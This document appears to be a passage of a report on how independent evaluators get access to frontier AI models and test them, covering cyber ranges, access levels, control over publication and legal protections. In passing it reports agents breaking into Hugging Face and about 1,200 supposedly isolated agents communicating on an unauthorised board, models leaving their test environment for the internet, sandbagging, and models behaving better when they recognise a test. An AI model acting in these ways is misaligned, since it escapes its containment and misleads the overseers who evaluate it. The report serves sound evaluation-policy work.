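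Successes need checking too, because the model may have seen the answer in training or the grader may have made a mistake. Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks for one of its nine tests, which makes memorised answers less likely. If the product uses two models, a success shows only that the combination can do the task.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no way in deliberately left for the model to find.

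Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

At the median price, the 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, a twentieth of what Consumer Reports paid for its RAV4. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

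According to Thesis9, Zero Energy had automatic defences, but no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models could have avoided detection. A configuration mistake gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. But the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

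The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards turned off, which is the condition that matters most to a customer. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use.

Nobody could have got these results from a public account. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before customers could use it. After the release, an evaluator with an ordinary account would probably have seen the model refuse at an early step, and couldn't have told whether it was able to finish. GPT-6 Astra also refuses far more hacking requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an evaluator who counted completed attacks through the API could have wrongly concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking.

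But the institute's test can't show how much help an ordinary customer could get from GPT-6.2 Astra, because that depends on the safeguards, which an evaluator has to test on the product as sold. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a submission from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that the European Commission be able to test models both with and without safeguards. This seems right, because the Commission would need both tests to learn what a model can do and how much of that customers can get with the safeguards on.

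Developers have good reason not to sell versions without safeguards to anonymous customers, because such versions would help real attackers and can cause trouble even in a test. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards. In one case the AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test more realistic, though it did not allow access for Zero Energy.

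### Reasoning, causes and models that nobody can buy

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary or none of it. The full text can show whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had "limited access to information" it needed to interpret the results. Uuk quotes both statements and argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that METR could read the model's reasoning in another evaluation that year. OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own, although METR could not verify this.

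To find out what inside a model causes a behaviour, evaluators need to examine or change the model itself. For example, a developer may train a model to forget how to make a dangerous substance. If the model then answers questions about the substance badly, that doesn't show whether it has really forgotten. Che and colleagues tested such models in 2025 by training them further, which was possible because the models' weights were public. As few as 16 training steps could undo the forgetting, so the knowledge was still there, or at least very easy to restore. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tested closed models with methods that need full access to a model's internals.

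Only the developer can supply a model that is not yet on sale. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest risk level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it had responded by testing its safeguards more thoroughly. Testers using a public account could have raised the concern only after the release, too late to prompt this extra testing beforehand.

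Some of the most serious problems may never reach a public product. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even so, no amount of testing the products on sale would have shown customers what those agents were doing.

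### Two proposed scales

Evaluators often report that they had "access" to a model without saying what kind. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales that would make such reports easier to compare. Charnock and colleagues describe three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Earlier checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the full reasoning, and filters that can be switched off | The hidden instructions, the topics in the training data and a list of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
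| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, log probabilities and the filters' decisions | Also the developer's test methods and the settings customers' requests run with | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal activity and the filters themselves | Also complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

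AL1, the lowest level on this scale, still gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets, so tests through a public account fall below it. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is probably the minimum that the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires.

The log probabilities in AL2 can greatly reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With log probabilities, she could see the answer's 0.1 percent probability after a single request.

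Time matters as much as access. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. But a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model before release.

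*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit of a whole company, including its security and internal use of AI. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the paper says neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

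The paper calls assessments based on public products "valuable but insufficient", partly because outsiders can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. Several contributors work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from more auditing. Their argument is still sound for claims about what happens inside a company, but it applies much less to a customer who wants to know which model writes the best code for the money.

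Developers have started to offer more access, though not always as much as they promise. OpenAI's chief executive said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Models that notice the test

An anonymous account hides the evaluator from the company, but the model may still recognise a test from the task itself, such as one involving a company with no real users or a temptation that is too convenient. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model can pick up this ability in training, whereas the Volkswagen diesels needed software written to detect tests.

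In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time. People did better, at 92 percent. Newer models may now do as well as people. OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

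A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can look safer than it is. Suppose a model deceives users in 5 percent of real situations where it could gain from doing so, but in only 1 percent of similar situations that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests and treats the rest as real, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1.8 percent. As with hand-picked graphics cards, running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

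Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that the model may have detected that it was being tested, rather than being honest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a related problem with the standard tests that companies use to report how well their models behave. It is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

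Ability tests suffer less when a model recognises that it is being tested, at least if it succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have realised that Zero Energy was a simulation, but it still had to find a way in. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test might be underperforming on purpose. In tests of behaviour, a bad result is more convincing than a good one. If a model lies even when it probably knows that someone is checking, there is little reason to expect it to be more honest with customers.

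An evaluator with a public account can make her tests look more like ordinary use, for instance by using real documents and requests. This is harder than disguising a benchmark app so that a phone doesn't detect it, because anything in the task can be a clue to a language model that it is being tested. With more access, the evaluator could also check the model's reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, though a model can detect a test without writing that down.

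The European Commission may soon be able to hide its tests from AI developers. Draft rules from March 2026 would let it require a developer to switch off any logging that might track an evaluation. Uuk supports this because a developer that could watch the test might adapt the model's behaviour to it. The rule would give the Commission some of the protection that a cover identity gives an inspector who buys a fridge. But the model would still receive every task and could recognise that it was being tested.

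## The terms on which developers grant deeper access

An evaluator who wants to test a model before its release, or without its safeguards, has to ask the developer. The developer can refuse or set conditions, much as Nvidia decided which outlets got the RTX 5060 driver early. AI developers often have better reasons than Nvidia did, because evaluators may see things that would help a competitor or an attacker. But the same conditions can also keep embarrassing results from the public.

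### What the developer can decide

The developer decides which evaluators get deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. A developer that can choose its evaluators can favor those whose methods suit it, though a refusal doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

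The developer also decides when testers can start and how long they can stay. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Later in the year, according to METR, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses.

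Which version testers receive matters most when they compare it with the product on sale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with the models' full reasoning. Customers could not buy this access, so METR had no independent way to check that these were the most capable models.

Developers have also given METR free tokens for its tests. These can be valuable when one attempt on a cyber range costs $85. METR could probably manage without them, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but a university group might not.

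### Who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

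Both companies were worried about trade secrets. Someone who works inside a company for months may learn how it trains its models and could take that knowledge to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The worry is reasonable, because METR works with several competitors and disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. However, a person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A rival would like to know how much computing power is behind a new model, for example, but that information also helps an evaluator judge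 how quickly the models are improving.

Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

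These replies confirm part of the account. A right to approve a report gives a company more power than a right to remove secrets, because the company can block a report that contains no secrets. New evaluators may well make mistakes, but the company could point those out in comments on a draft. Stiftung Warentest shows manufacturers its measurements before publication but doesn't let them veto the test.

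On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

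### What the developers removed

METR's 2026 reports show how such terms work in practice. The account of the Hugging Face investigation comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (Radar Digital, 2026). The two later reports are *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

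| METR's report | What METR saw | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI, August | More than 1,000 agent logs | Remove non-public information | The evaluators identified the important cuts, and changed some structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments |
| Misalignment risks, Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes |
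| AI-driven research, Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Remove non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but removed a great deal in November, when it had less. This is probably because METR had seen much more by then, so there was more to keep secret. Readers therefore can't judge an evaluator's independence by the number of cuts. It matters more whether the evaluator could state its conclusion and disclose that something had been removed.

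In November, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

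Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public report with the private version, which nobody with only a public account could have done. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

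Still, readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, particularly without settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. That is a good argument for publishing more evidence, though a partly redacted report is more useful than none.

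### A dispute over talking to METR

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. On October 9, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

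Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee authorised to talk to an evaluator can still share something he shouldn't, and a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish an employee for being too frank. In either case, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, as the three researchers feared. A developer could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they can share with an evaluator and appointing someone independent they can ask when unsure.

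### What ordinary customers agree to

Paying for an ordinary account avoids these negotiations, but the evaluator still has to accept the developer's terms of service. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to bypass its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy forbade jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) to get harmful answers, unless the company had given permission. Google's policy on generative AI also forbade getting around safety filters, though the company could make exceptions for scientific or educational work.

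Sending a model ordinary maths questions breaks none of these rules, but testing how readily it helps with hacking may break all of them. A developer that notices such a test can close the evaluator's account partway through.

Google Cloud's terms have also allowed customers to publish benchmark results if they include everything needed to repeat the test and let Google test their own products in return. The first condition is a good one. OpenAI and Anthropic have forbidden customers to use their services to develop competing models, which could be a problem for an evaluator who wants to train her own model on their models' answers.

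Testing anonymously can also breach a developer's terms. OpenAI's terms required accurate information from anyone opening an account, and in 2025 the company began asking organisations for government ID before giving them some of its most advanced models through the API. The law allows an EU inspector to order a fridge under a cover identity, but an AI researcher who invents a name has no such protection. She would do better to ask a colleague whom the developer doesn't know to open an account in his own name and run the tests.

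### A safe harbour for researchers

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and report faults responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so a university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance. But if the developer then learns which accounts to leave alone, it knows which accounts are running tests, and the researchers are no longer anonymous. A fair appeal process avoids this problem, because a researcher can test anonymously and identify herself only if the developer suspends her account. She would lose some time, but the results she had already collected would still come from an ordinary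 account.

Governments and companies have adopted narrower protections. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover tests for problems other than security faults, such as racial bias.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It thought researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own services, which an exemption would not change. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security faults, published a standard promise that AI companies can adopt to protect good-faith research. The promise covers researchers only when they test the models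 of companies that have adopted it.

### Access that does not depend on goodwill

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

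These enforcement powers date from August 2026, and the Commission can use them without the developer's consent. They resemble an inspector's power to make a fridge manufacturer hand over its software. But the developer still supplies the model, so a test on an ordinary account would be a useful check.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, also requires outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, signatories must give evaluators access to several things, including the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can skip the evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or has found no suitable evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The code still leaves the developer to arrange the evaluation.

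The US government tests models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. Its testing centre, CAISI, has such agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press. A planned mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day window, The Next Web reported.

Even so, a developer may not feel free to refuse. In June 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6. It has more power than METR to insist on a test, but it has not published the framework for these reviews, so customers can't tell what a model had to pass. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed list of tests could show attackers what the government had overlooked,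 but it could publish the general criteria without that risk.

Evaluators embedded in a company get the deepest access, but the company usually invites them and sometimes pays for their work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic is right, because an evaluator paid from a common fund has less to lose by publishing a bad result.

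Competitors could also test each other. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes talks about such an arrangement. A rival has the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them, and a developer would be especially reluctant to trust it with secrets.

### Testing the supplied version and the public one

An evaluator can combine deep access with an anonymous purchase. She first uses the deep access to test the version the developer supplies. After the release, she repeats some of the tests through ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to her.

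She should first ask the developer for two versions of the model, one without safeguards and one set up exactly as customers will get it. With only the first, she couldn't tell whether a difference from the public service came from the model or from the filters. She should then choose harmless tasks that the filters should leave alone, such as finding ordinary programming bugs, and run them with the same settings and tools on both versions and later on the public service.

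Suppose she gives 400 such tasks to the supplied customer version and to the public service. The supplied version solves 280, or 70 percent, and the public service solves 256, or 64 percent.

| | Public service succeeds | Public service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied version succeeds | 240 | 40 |
| Supplied version fails | 16 | 104 |

The two differ on 56 tasks. If they were equally good, each should win about half of those, and a split as uneven as 40 to 16 would happen only about once in 500 attempts. Using the same tasks for both makes the comparison much more sensitive. If she had used a separate set of 400 tasks for each, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 6.5 percentage points, and a six-point gap could easily have been luck.

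If a tester reuses the same tasks, the developer could recognise them, because it may have kept them from the earlier test. To check for this, she can reword some of them, hold others back for the public service, and see whether the model does suspiciously well on the familiar ones. The AI Security Institute's smaller tasks cost $15 each with Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price running all 400 on the public service would cost $6,000.

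She can also compare the two sets of answers directly, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama models. Outsiders normally lack a reference copy of a closed model, but the supplied customer version can serve as one if the developer supplies what it plans to sell.

If the results disagree, the developer may have released a later checkpoint, stored the weights less precisely or changed the hidden instructions, or its servers may have a bug, so she shouldn't assume that it cheated. She should run the supplied version again on the same day and ask the developer to explain the gap, and then she can test the explanation. If the gap remains, she should warn readers that her other findings may not apply to the product, especially if she was testing for dangerous abilities and the public service did better.

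If the results agreed, she could reasonably apply her deeper findings, such as what the model can do without safeguards, to the model behind the public service. If the 56 tasks had split evenly, she could have ruled out an average difference of more than about four points on tasks like these. But the two versions could still differ on tasks she didn't repeat. They could also share a fault, for example if both were trained on the questions or both detected that they were being tested. She still has to test the safeguards on the public service.

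For this design, the access agreement must let the evaluator keep the supplied version for a few weeks after release and publish its scores on the repeated tasks. The developer should also agree in advance to tests from accounts it can't identify, and promise to restore any of them it suspends. The developer would then know that a test was coming but not which customer was running it, as with Stiftung Warentest's tests of washing machines.

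Evaluators already do parts of this. The AI Security Institute retested Claude Mythos Preview, ARC Prize retested o3, and Artificial Analysis uses anonymous accounts. But no AI evaluator seems to routinely follow a deep test of a supplied model with a matching anonymous test of the public service. METR's list of its work includes evaluations before release, reviews of company reports and attacks on monitoring systems, but no anonymous retest. Consumer Reports comes closer with the cars it borrows first and buys later.
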